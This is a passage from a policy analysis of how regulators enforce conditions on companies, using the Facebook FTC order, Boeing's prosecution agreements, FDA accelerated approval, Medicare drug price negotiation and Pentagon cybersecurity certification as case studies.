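The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, argued that the violations came directly from Facebook's business of tracking people and selling advertising aimed at them. The order left that business alone and let Facebook decide how much privacy was appropriate. Chopra also objected to the settlement's immunity for executives. His statement that "breaking the law has to be riskier than following it" (quoted by JD Supra) is close to the compliance condition C ≤ pL.

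The penalty was the largest that any government had imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy, but it equalled only about a month of Facebook's revenue, which ETCentric's *Facebook Agrees to Record FTC Fine, Extensive Oversight* puts at $56 billion a year. MIT Technology Review pointed out that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. Facebook had warned investors months earlier that it might have to pay up to $5 billion, so the rise shows mainly that they had feared something worse, not that the company had profited from its violations. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted to take Facebook to court.

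The three commissioners in the majority replied that even if the FTC had won in court, a judge would probably not have imposed so large a penalty or let the agency redesign the company's management. They were probably right about the management changes, since judges rarely reorganise a company's board over a privacy violation.

Their argument about money looks weaker after a trial in New Mexico. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had wilfully lied 26 times (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). Some of the lies concerned its investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The next month a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The state sued under its own law and had years of further evidence, and an appeal could reduce the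 award. The FTC could not have counted on such a result in 2019, but it also could not have been certain that a trial would bring in less than the settlement.

### Who can tighten the order

In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching its obligations again. The agency said the assessor appointed under the new rules had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which suggests that the stricter assessments worked better than PwC's. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from young users' data and to limit its use of facial recognition, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. Meta disputed the allegations and went to court to stop the FTC from changing the terms.

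Meta and the FTC disagree about whether the agency or the court controls the settlement, which took effect in 2020 after a federal judge approved it. The FTC argues that the new terms are its own administrative order, which the law lets it modify. The D.C. Circuit (2024) noted that Meta had agreed to let the FTC reopen the 2012 case and had waived its right to challenge the resulting order. Meta argues that it consented only to the changes it negotiated, and that the FTC needs the court's permission to go further.

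Judges at first refused to stop the FTC, but in May 2025 an appeals court revived one of Meta's challenges and sent it back to the trial judge (Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025)). In April 2026 the government, now under President Trump, was still defending the FTC's power to reopen the order (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). At a hearing in November, Meta's lawyer argued that only the court had jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). More than three years after the FTC proposed the new restrictions, none is in force.

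The ruling will have a drawback whichever side wins. If the FTC can rewrite an order whenever it finds a breach, companies get less certainty from settling and have more reason to fight from the start. If it can't, the FTC must work for 20 years with terms it wrote for an earlier version of the business, and its main response to a breach is another lawsuit.

### Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement

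Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Two of its technical pilots misled the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training airline pilots would need, so the group approved the training without accurate information about the software. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March.

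In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and, on the same day, agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years. If Boeing kept its promises, the department would then drop the charge. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion:

- $1.77 billion to airlines that could not fly their grounded aircraft, minus anything Boeing had already paid them;
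- $500 million to the families of the people who died;
- a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

The penalty equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding flight-simulator training, and was the lowest the sentencing guidelines suggested. A fine equal to the gain deters only a firm that is certain it will be caught. Most of the announced total was compensation to families and airlines, which added to Boeing's costs, as did the grounding.

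Boeing also promised to run a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud, and to report any evidence of fraud against regulators or airlines. It had to report on its progress at least every three months. The department did not appoint an independent monitor. It reasoned that the misconduct had not been widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that Boeing had already begun to improve. The agreement also listed Boeing's criminal conviction in 1989, its non-prosecution agreement over procurement fraud in 2006 and its FAA settlement over safety and quality in 2015.

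Boeing agreed that the department could decide in its sole discretion whether Boeing had breached the agreement, and could use Boeing's signed confession at trial. Under the Live Nation decrees, the department would have had to prove a breach to a judge. The threat against Boeing was therefore unusually strong on paper, but detection was weak because the department had made Boeing the main source of information about its own conduct.

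### The door plug and the finding of breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that secured it. Boeing had no record of the removal.

In May the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. It gave its reasons in an attachment to its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing's own safety assessments between 2021 and 2023 had found that doing work out of sequence could lead it to deliver an unsafe aircraft, but executives prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over reducing such work. Boeing's compliance department took no part in the assessments, so it did not consider whether workers might produce incomplete or false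 records. Boeing relies on those records when it certifies to the FAA that an aircraft is fit to fly.

Boeing denied that it had breached the agreement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that defends business interests, thought the department was reacting to the accident at least as much as to any serious breach. The timing supports this suspicion, and a promise to "foster a culture of ethics" is open to interpretation. But the safety assessments predate the accident, so the department had other evidence of a problem. Still, three years of progress reports had not led the department to declare a breach.

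### From a guilty plea to a consultant

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years' probation and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor, according to Fortune (2025), and that Boeing could veto the government's choice. He set a trial for June 2025. Before it began, the Justice Department, by then under the Trump administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement under which it dropped the charge.

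| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Postponed | Guilty plea | Dropped |
| New criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Payment to families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million more |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside supervision | None | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
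| Length | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years |

O'Connor had objected to Boeing's influence over the monitor, but Boeing ended up choosing its own consultant. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he wrote that the new agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He called the department's argument that it might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime.

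He dismissed the charge anyway in November 2025. Under the case law, a judge who thinks the deal is poor can still refuse such a request only if prosecutors act in bad faith or give no real reasons. A refusal might also have achieved little, because the department had already agreed not to prosecute Boeing even if the judge refused to dismiss the charge.

Some of the families appealed. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges held that the victims' rights law gave them no power to review whether dropping the case served the public. They also concluded that the department could bring the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026)). In July, an appeals court ruled that shareholders could not sue as a class over claims that Boeing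 had overstated its commitment to safety before the panel accident (Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026)).

### A supplier too important to exclude

A criminal conviction can cost a government contractor far more than a fine, because federal agencies can debar the company, or exclude it from new government contracts, usually for up to three years. Fraud is one of the grounds for debarment, but a conviction does not trigger it automatically. Officials decide whether the company is responsible enough to work for the government, and an agency can make an exception if it has a compelling reason.

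Boeing was the country's second-biggest defence contractor when it signed the 2021 agreement, according to NPR's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Over 737 Max Fraud* (2021). It is also the only American manufacturer of large airliners and employs about 170,000 people. If the Pentagon excluded it for three years, the Air Force would have no American source of new refuelling tankers. This dependence made the threat of exclusion less credible, as with SpaceX. In March 2025, with the criminal charge still pending, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the Air Force's next fighter jet.

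The government had excluded part of Boeing before, when another supplier was available. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained documents belonging to Lockheed Martin, its rival for rocket launches. The Air Force moved seven launches to Lockheed, but even then it waived the suspension for some work and lifted it after 20 months. A threat to exclude one division is also more credible than a threat to exclude a whole company.

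Without debarment, a conviction would have added little to Boeing's direct financial cost. The maximum fine was $487.2 million, less than three days of Boeing's 2024 revenue, and the two agreements already brought its criminal penalties to that amount. Boeing still had reason to avoid a conviction, which could have brought probation, a court-supervised monitor and lasting damage to its reputation.

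Prosecutors also hesitate to convict large employers because innocent people may lose their jobs. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was indicted and convicted in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Under Justice Department guidelines, prosecutors should weigh such consequences. Neither of Boeing's agreements lists the company's importance as a supplier or employer among the reasons for leniency, so it can only be inferred that this importance influenced prosecutors. Boeing's willingness to plead guilty in 2024 is consistent with that inference, since a company that expected to lose its government contracts would have had a strong reason to fight the charge.

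### Would a trial have achieved more?

The Justice Department defended the 2025 agreement as a way to secure money and reforms at once, without an uncertain trial. It noted that a jury had acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots. Under the agreement, Boeing would pay the maximum fine, give the families another $444.5 million and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Some of the families supported it. A jury cannot order a company to redesign its compliance programme, and a judge can do so only after a conviction.

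This defence is not very convincing for Boeing. O'Connor answered that the pilot had presented himself as a scapegoat for failures across the company, an argument Boeing could hardly make. The department had also obtained nearly the same reforms in the plea deal, along with a guilty plea and an independent monitor. It could have tried to negotiate a new way of choosing the monitor. The defence is more convincing for the 2019 Facebook settlement, because the FTC had no confession and wanted changes to the company's management that a court might never have ordered.

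Two well-known failures are not enough to estimate how often firms reoffend after such settlements, and there is little systematic evidence. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether these agreements worked. In 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That figure counts settlements, so it doesn't give the share of companies that reoffended. Large companies may also settle repeatedly because they have more employees who can break the law and more regulators watching them. Nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved after a trial.

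The department sometimes carries out its threat. The telecoms company Ericsson settled bribery charges in 2019, breached the agreement and pleaded guilty in 2023, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Ericsson paid hundreds of millions of dollars in further penalties. It had withheld evidence from prosecutors, which is easier to prove than the failure of a compliance programme.

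## Drug approval and Medicare sales

Drug companies need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, then covers much of what they sell. Both the FDA and Medicare attach conditions. The FDA lets companies sell some drugs on early evidence if they promise to finish the research afterwards, and a 2022 law makes companies negotiate the prices of some of the drugs that cost Medicare the most. Companies have often been late with the research, but none has yet withdrawn from the price negotiations.

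### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients before the FDA approves it. The trials can take years, and some patients with serious diseases would die waiting. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore offered accelerated approval, which works in four steps:

1. The company shows that the drug affects an early sign of benefit, such as the size of a tumour.
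2. If the disease is serious and the drug promises a real advantage over existing treatments, the FDA approves it on that evidence.
3. The company commits to complete a confirmatory trial, which tests whether patients actually do better.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants ordinary approval. If it fails, or the company doesn't carry it out, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

The company can charge full price from the second step. A successful trial mostly protects existing sales, while a failed one may end them, so a company that doubts its drug has reason to run the trial slowly. Delay can earn the company money here, whereas it pushes merging firms to settle.

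In September 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed accelerated approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* and found 104 with unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and almost twelve years late. The share of trials that end up late is probably higher than one third, because many of the unfinished trials had probably not reached their deadlines. A quarter of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 came in 2020 and 2021, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*.

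The 35 late approvals covered 18 drugs, because the FDA can approve one drug for several uses. Medicare and Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, spent more than $18 billion on those drugs from 2018 to 2021. That is about $250 million per drug per year, which shows how much a company can earn while its trial is late. Some of the drugs may work well, so the money was not necessarily wasted.

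Some delays are unintentional. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag* gives two common causes from the review: the standard treatment changes during the trial, or one company sells the drug to another.

### Makena

The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The main evidence was a trial of 463 women, in which women who took the drug were less likely to give birth early. The FDA's approval letter required a second trial, later called PROLONG, to test whether the drug improved the babies' health.

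The PROLONG trial took nine years to recruit about 1,700 women. Once doctors in the United States could prescribe Makena, many women there did not want to risk getting a placebo, so most participants came from other countries. In 2019 the results showed no benefit.

The FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of Makena in 2020. The drug's owner, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022 (MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*). Covis wanted the FDA to wait for another study and to narrow the drug's use in the meantime, according to Reuters' *US FDA withdraws approval for Covis Pharma's preterm birth prevention drug* (2023). It argued that the PROLONG trial had enrolled too few of the high-risk American women who might benefit most. This was a reasonable scientific argument, but Covis could keep selling Makena while the FDA considered it. In April 2023 the FDA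 ordered the drug off the market immediately, twelve years after approving it and about four years after the trial failed.

Detection was easy because the FDA knew the trial's deadline and received its results. But the expected loss, pL in the compliance condition C ≤ pL, was small because the FDA took so long to withdraw the drug. RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* notes that the agency had for years largely relied on companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily after a failed trial.

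### Has the 2022 law shortened the delays?

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The company must also report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug. The FDA's cancer officials had already urged companies to start the trial before approval. They preferred designs that show early whether patients benefit, according to CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*.

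Starting a trial early should help, because patients are more willing to join when they can't get the drug any other way. But PROLONG had been recruiting for more than a year when the FDA approved Makena, so this rule alone would not have prevented the delay. The faster withdrawal procedure would probably have helped more.

It is too early to say whether the law has worked, because many trials for drugs approved since 2023 have not reached their deadlines. The inspector general's count dates from May 2022, before the law passed. A study reported in April 2023 found that half of confirmatory studies were late, but it also covered drugs approved under the old rules. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that delays got worse. Before Congress acted, the FDA had already become quicker to remove drugs. Of the 35 accelerated approvals withdrawn between 1992 and the 2022 review,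 18 ended after January 2021. This suggests that the threat of withdrawal became more credible, but it doesn't show that companies finish their trials sooner.

### Nuclear power: proof first

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, requires proof that a new reactor meets the terms of its licence before it can run. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia got a licence for two new reactors in 2012, but they couldn't load fuel into the first until 2022, after showing the NRC that it had passed the many tests and inspections the licence required. Delay costs the owner money because a reactor earns nothing until it passes. NRC inspectors also work full time at each plant.

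Even this system can fail once a plant is running and its owner would lose money by shutting it down. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and prepared to order it to shut down by the end of the year, but then let the owner run it until February 2002. During the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid, damage that the on-site inspectors had missed.

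Demanding proof before approving a drug also harms patients who can't wait for it. Governments that want to test AI models before release face a similar trade-off, though waiting for most software is less dangerous than waiting for a cancer drug.

### The choice Medicare gives drug companies

When Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare in 2003, it barred the government from negotiating prices. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 changed this for some of the drugs on which Medicare spends the most, if they have been on the market for at least seven years and have no generic competitor. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, picks the drugs each year. The company that makes a selected drug has three options, described in the Third Circuit's *Janssen Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Sec'y of HHS* (2025):

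- It can negotiate. CMS makes an offer, and the company has 30 days to accept it or make a counteroffer. The law caps the price at 75% of a benchmark based on private sales, or at 65% or 40% for older drugs.
- It can refuse and pay an excise tax on the drug. The tax starts at 185.71% of the sale price and reaches 1,900% after 270 days.
- It can leave the Medicare discount programme and the Medicaid rebate programme with all its drugs, including those CMS did not select.

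The tax is so high that no company could sensibly pay it. On a sale of $100, the company would owe $185.71 on the first day and eventually $1,900. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, calculated that refusing to negotiate over its blood thinner Xarelto would probably cost it more than $90 billion in the first year, which is more than Johnson & Johnson's worldwide sales in 2023. That estimate is based on taxing every sale in the United States, but the tax authorities say the tax covers only sales to Medicare patients. Congress's forecasters expected a nearly identical tax in an earlier bill to raise no revenue, because they assumed that nobody would pay it.

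Leaving Medicare and Medicaid is unattractive because the federal government pays for almost half of all American spending on prescription drugs. A company that leaves to avoid a lower price on one drug puts its federal sales of every drug at risk. *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Gilead expects the new price for its HIV drug Biktarvy to reduce sales by about $1.5 billion. Gilead would rather accept that loss than give up its Medicare and Medicaid business.

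The threat of the tax is also more credible than most because the law imposes it automatically. No official has to decide whether to punish an important supplier, as the Pentagon would have to with SpaceX or Boeing. The government could still come under pressure if a company withdrew a drug that patients couldn't replace, but no company has tested this.

Once a company has agreed to a price, it can expect to lose money by overcharging. It must pay ten times the overcharge on every unit. With that penalty alone, overcharging would be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below 10%. Pharmacies and insurers can see what they pay, so the real chance is probably far higher. The law adds a penalty of $1 million for each day that a company violates its agreement.

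### What the negotiations have achieved

CMS has completed three rounds of price negotiations. The table shows how much CMS estimates Medicare would have saved if the new prices had applied in an earlier year.

| Round | Prices start | Drugs with agreed prices | Estimated yearly saving | Cut in net spending on those drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2026 | 10 | $6 billion | 22% |
| Second | 2027 | 15 | $12 billion | 44% |
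| Third | 2028 | 13 | $9.2 billion | 45% |

Companies agreed to a price for every drug that stayed in the programme. CMS selected 15 drugs for the third round, but two dropped out because they now had cheaper competitors, and a court order removed Botox. CMS also renegotiated the price of one drug from the second round. In total, 37 different drugs now have negotiated prices.

The companies had some influence over the prices. In the third round, CMS raised its offer for every drug and accepted the company's revised counteroffer in five cases, according to CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*. Four companies accepted a written final offer. The agreed prices were between 34% and 84% below what Medicare paid in 2025 before rebates. In the second round, prices were on average about 28% below the estimated legal maximum (Manatt's *CMS Obtains Meaningful Discounts for IPAY 2027 Selected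 Drugs*), so CMS obtained larger discounts than the cap alone would have produced.

The savings may be smaller than they look. AMCP's *CMS Releases IPAY 2027 Negotiated Prices* (2025) notes that CMS compares the new prices with those of an earlier year, although prices might have changed anyway. CMS also leaves out discounts that companies already pay under another Medicare programme. Including them would reduce the second-round saving to $8.5 billion and the third-round saving to $5.5 billion.

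Lower prices could also discourage research, another example of the hold-up problem. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would prevent about 13 of 1,300 new drugs over 30 years. Drug companies expect a larger effect.

### When a condition violates the constitution

Several companies sued, arguing that the government had forced them to sell. They relied partly on the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which says the government may not make a benefit conditional on giving up a constitutional right that it could not take directly, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether.

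The Supreme Court developed one version of the doctrine in disputes over building permits. In *Nollan* (1987), California would let a family build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The state said the house would block the view of the sea from the road, but a path along the beach would not restore that view. The Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus" to the harm the permit would cause. In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city required a shop owner to give up land for a flood plain and a cycle path in exchange for permission to expand. The Court added that a condition must be roughly proportional to the harm.

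*Koontz* (2013) extended both tests. A Florida water agency had refused a permit to a landowner who would not pay to improve wetlands elsewhere. The Court held that the tests apply to demands for money, and that they apply even when the owner refuses the condition and is denied the permit. It explained that a permit is often worth far more than the property the government wants, so owners will give up things the government has no right to demand. In the terms used earlier, V − O is much larger than C. Ginsburg and Wright object to merger settlements that pay for unrelated projects for a similar reason, although courts have applied the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests only to land use.

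Another version protects speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), or AOSI, the Supreme Court struck down a condition that groups fighting HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive government funding. The government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what a group says outside the funded programme. This distinction also matters for Anthropic's constitutional claims in its dispute over government contracts.

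### How the courts answered the drug companies

Janssen and Bristol Myers Squibb argued that the law took their property without fair payment. They also objected to signing contracts that said they had agreed to a "maximum fair price", because they considered the price unfair and did not believe they had agreed to it. In September 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected both claims by two votes to one.

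The majority held that the companies took part voluntarily because they could stop selling through the federal programmes, and that losing a great deal of money by leaving was not legal compulsion. The judges noted that a company selling weapons that only the government can legally buy still acts voluntarily. They declined to apply *Nollan* and *Dolan* to Medicare and added that the law would pass those tests anyway, since lower prices serve Medicare's purpose and the companies get access to a huge market in return. The speech claim failed because the words were part of an ordinary contract, and the companies remained free to criticise the programme.

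Judge Thomas Hardiman disagreed that the companies could really leave. He accepted that the government may refuse to buy a drug and may set the price it pays. But under the law, a company that wants to leave Medicare's discount programme must wait between 11 and 23 months and owes the excise tax in the meantime. To avoid the tax in the first round, the companies would have had to give notice in January 2022, before the law existed.

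CMS had promised to release companies after 30 days, using its power to end agreements for "good cause". The majority thought this was lawful, but Hardiman thought Congress had meant that power for misconduct, so CMS could not use it to save the law. His argument is fairly strong, because without the 30-day exit the tax would punish any company that tried to leave. The companies' freedom to refuse therefore depends heavily on a promise by the agency they are negotiating with, although the majority said a court might stop CMS from breaking it.

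Other appeals courts have sided with the government. The Second Circuit rejected similar claims by Boehringer Ingelheim, partly because the programme did not affect its private sales (ElderLawAnswers' *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program Constitutional*). The Fifth Circuit rejected arguments about due process, excessive fines and the separation of powers (Law360's *5th Circ. Upholds Drug Negotiations In Blow To Big Pharma*). On 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear appeals from six companies (Bloomberg Law's *Drug Companies Spurned by Supreme Court on Price Negotiation Law* (2026)). The refusal, which came without reasons, leaves the earlier rulings in place but does not settle the question nationally. In August, courts in Maryland and Washington, D.C., rejected further suits by AstraZeneca and Merck (Dunleavy (2026), *Merck, AZ lawsuits against Medicare price negotiations swatted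 down*).

Companies have had more success arguing that CMS misread the law. A judge exempted Botox because the law excludes some products made from human plasma (Law360's *Botox Exempt From Medicare Price Talks, Judge Rules*), and that case continues. AstraZeneca has appealed over CMS's practice of counting several drugs as one. A D.C. Circuit panel let Teva challenge the rules for selecting drugs. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, warning that the ruling could cause "chaos" and raise some prices by more than 550% (Law360's *Teva Ruling Creates Medicare Drug 'Chaos,' Full DC Circ. Told*).

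## Cybersecurity rules for defence contractors

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many of them keep sensitive military information on their own computers, where foreign hackers can steal it. Since the end of 2017 the department has required firms that hold such information to use 110 security controls, and it has tried several ways of checking whether they do. These rules are the closest precedent for AI safety among cases in which a government made contracts depend on technical practices that an outsider can check.

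### From self-attestation to scores

The 110 controls come from NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They protect "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings, which the government doesn't want made public. A firm must, for example, fix known flaws in its software and limit who can open which files. A clause in defence contracts required firms to adopt the standard by 31 December 2017 and to pass the duty on to subcontractors that handled the information.

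The department relied on self-attestation, in which a firm stated that it complied simply by bidding for the contract. The firm could leave out some controls if it wrote a plan for adding them later.

In 2019 the department's Inspector General reported that contractors did not use the controls consistently and that some did not enforce strong passwords. In 2022, more than four years after the deadline, the Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the standard, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The sample was small, and a firm violates the standard if it misses a single control, so the result doesn't show how insecure the firms were.

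From November 2020, firms had to score themselves and file the result in a government database before they could win new contracts. A firm scores 110 if it has every control in place, and loses one, three or five points for each missing control, depending on how much the control matters. The lowest possible score is −203. The rule set no minimum, so a firm could report a very low score and still win a contract. Government staff checked some scores, but most firms' self-assessments went unchecked.

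The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits outside assessors, found self-assessment unreliable when it had to meet the standard itself. Its own checks were less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the official assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a weakness to their managers are reporting a failure in their own work. The Cyber AB benefits if the government requires outside assessment, but here it was admitting a fault of its own.

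### How an assessor checks one control

Control 3.5.3 requires multi-factor authentication, so a user needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The Cyber AB considers it the most useful control against the attacks that defence firms report most often. NIST's assessment guide divides the control into four objectives, and the firm must meet all of them.

| What must be true | How an assessor might check it |
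|---|---|
| The firm has identified its privileged accounts, which can change how the system works | Compare the firm's list with the accounts on its servers |
| Privileged users need a second factor when they log in at the machine itself | Watch an administrator log in at a server |
| Privileged users need a second factor when they log in over the network | Watch the administrator log in from another computer |
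| Ordinary users need a second factor when they log in over the network | Inspect the settings and ask an employee to log in |

An assessor can examine documents and settings, interview staff and test the system. The 110 controls contain 320 objectives of this kind.

Suppose a firm has the other 109 controls in place. If it doesn't use multi-factor authentication at all, it loses five points and scores 105. If only administrators and remote workers use it, the firm loses three points and scores 107.

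The department built the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) on these scores, and a firm with 107 still fails it. A firm that scores at least 88 can pass conditionally and get 180 days to fix what is missing, but with few exceptions only if each missing control is worth one point. So a firm that lacks 20 one-point controls may pass conditionally with a score of 90, while the firm with 107 must first add a second login factor for its office staff.

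Two assessors who watch the same log-in should agree on whether it uses a second factor, which makes this duty far easier to verify than Boeing's promise to foster a culture of ethics. Some of the other controls leave more to judgment, especially those that require written policies and risk assessments. The Cyber AB complains that the standard does not make clear how much detail these documents need, so firms write more than necessary as a precaution. An assessor also sees only how the system works during the week of the assessment, and the firm could switch off the second factor a month later.

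### What CMMC added

The department began developing CMMC in 2019. Firms complained about its cost and complexity, and the department simplified it in 2021, finished the main rule in 2024 and started putting the requirement into contracts on 10 November 2025. The level a firm needs depends on the information it handles.

| Level | Information | Controls | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
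| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The firm | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm or, for defence-related information, an outside assessor | Every 3 years |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | 134 | Government staff | Every 3 years |

Firms at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. For the first year, contracts would mostly require self-assessments. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many Level 2 firms to get a third-party assessment before they could win a contract. The department planned to apply the full programme to all covered contracts by November 2028.

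The firm chooses and pays its assessor, as Facebook did with PwC, but a CMMC assessor checks 320 objectives that the firm cannot rewrite. The assessor must also pass a government assessment against the same 110 controls and upload its findings to a government database.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended Phase II. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were pushing innovative companies out of defence work. The department had to remove the requirements for third-party and Level 3 assessments from its current contracts and requests for bids, according to Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). The 110 controls remain compulsory, but during the suspension the department relies on self-assessments and a few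 government checks.

There were also too few assessors. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said they could not finish the necessary assessments by November (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). When the department wrote the rule, it estimated that about 76,600 firms would need a third-party assessment at Level 2. By August 2026, the Cyber AB had counted about 2,000 certificates, less than 3% of that number. Many of the other firms had not applied, so they were not all waiting for an assessor.

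The supply of assessors was growing quickly. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and by August the Cyber AB counted more than 110 organisations and 1,100 assessors. But assessing 76,600 firms every three years would mean about 25,500 assessments a year. The rules require at least three certified assessors for each assessment, so 1,100 people could form about 370 teams, each of which would have to complete about 70 assessments a year. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. It suggested reducing the minimum team size to two and replacing a government background check that takes several months.

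The shortage made the department's threat hard to believe. The Pentagon can easily do without one small supplier, but not without tens of thousands at once. If it had enforced the deadline, it would have had to stop buying from most of the firms concerned or give them waivers, and GAO had warned in March that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. Unlike SpaceX and Boeing, which were each too important to exclude, these firms were protected by their numbers. A firm that expected to avoid exclusion had good reason to put off paying for an assessment.

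Firms that had waited benefited from the suspension, while about 2,000 others had paid for certificates that no longer gave them an advantage in bidding. Assessors had also invested in training and in securing their own systems because the government asked them to, and the Cyber AB says they could not survive another long interruption. If the department sets a new deadline, certified firms and assessors will have less reason to believe it.

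The department asked contractors how to reform the programme and received more than 1,100 responses. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes Davies as saying that more than half supported the pause. Firms that disliked the programme were probably more likely to respond, so the responses are weak evidence of what contractors as a whole think. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

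Despite the pause in Phase 2 of CMMC, most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Large contractors often require Level 2 from their suppliers even when the government doesn't, because a supplier's failure could put the contractor in breach of its own contracts.

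### The False Claims Act

While firms still assess themselves, the main threat to one that lies about its score is the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm can be liable for filing a high score without checking its systems, but not for an honest mistake. Officials can also debar the firm from new contracts.

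A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the money. This gives employees a reason to report their employer, which raises p, the chance of catching a firm that cheats, even where no inspector ever visits. Whistleblowers started all three of these cases, which the Justice Department settled in 2025:

- MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, paid $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The whistleblower got $851,000.
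- Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the Raytheon business involved, paid $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had used an internal network that did not meet the rules for work on 29 contracts and subcontracts. The companies did not admit liability.
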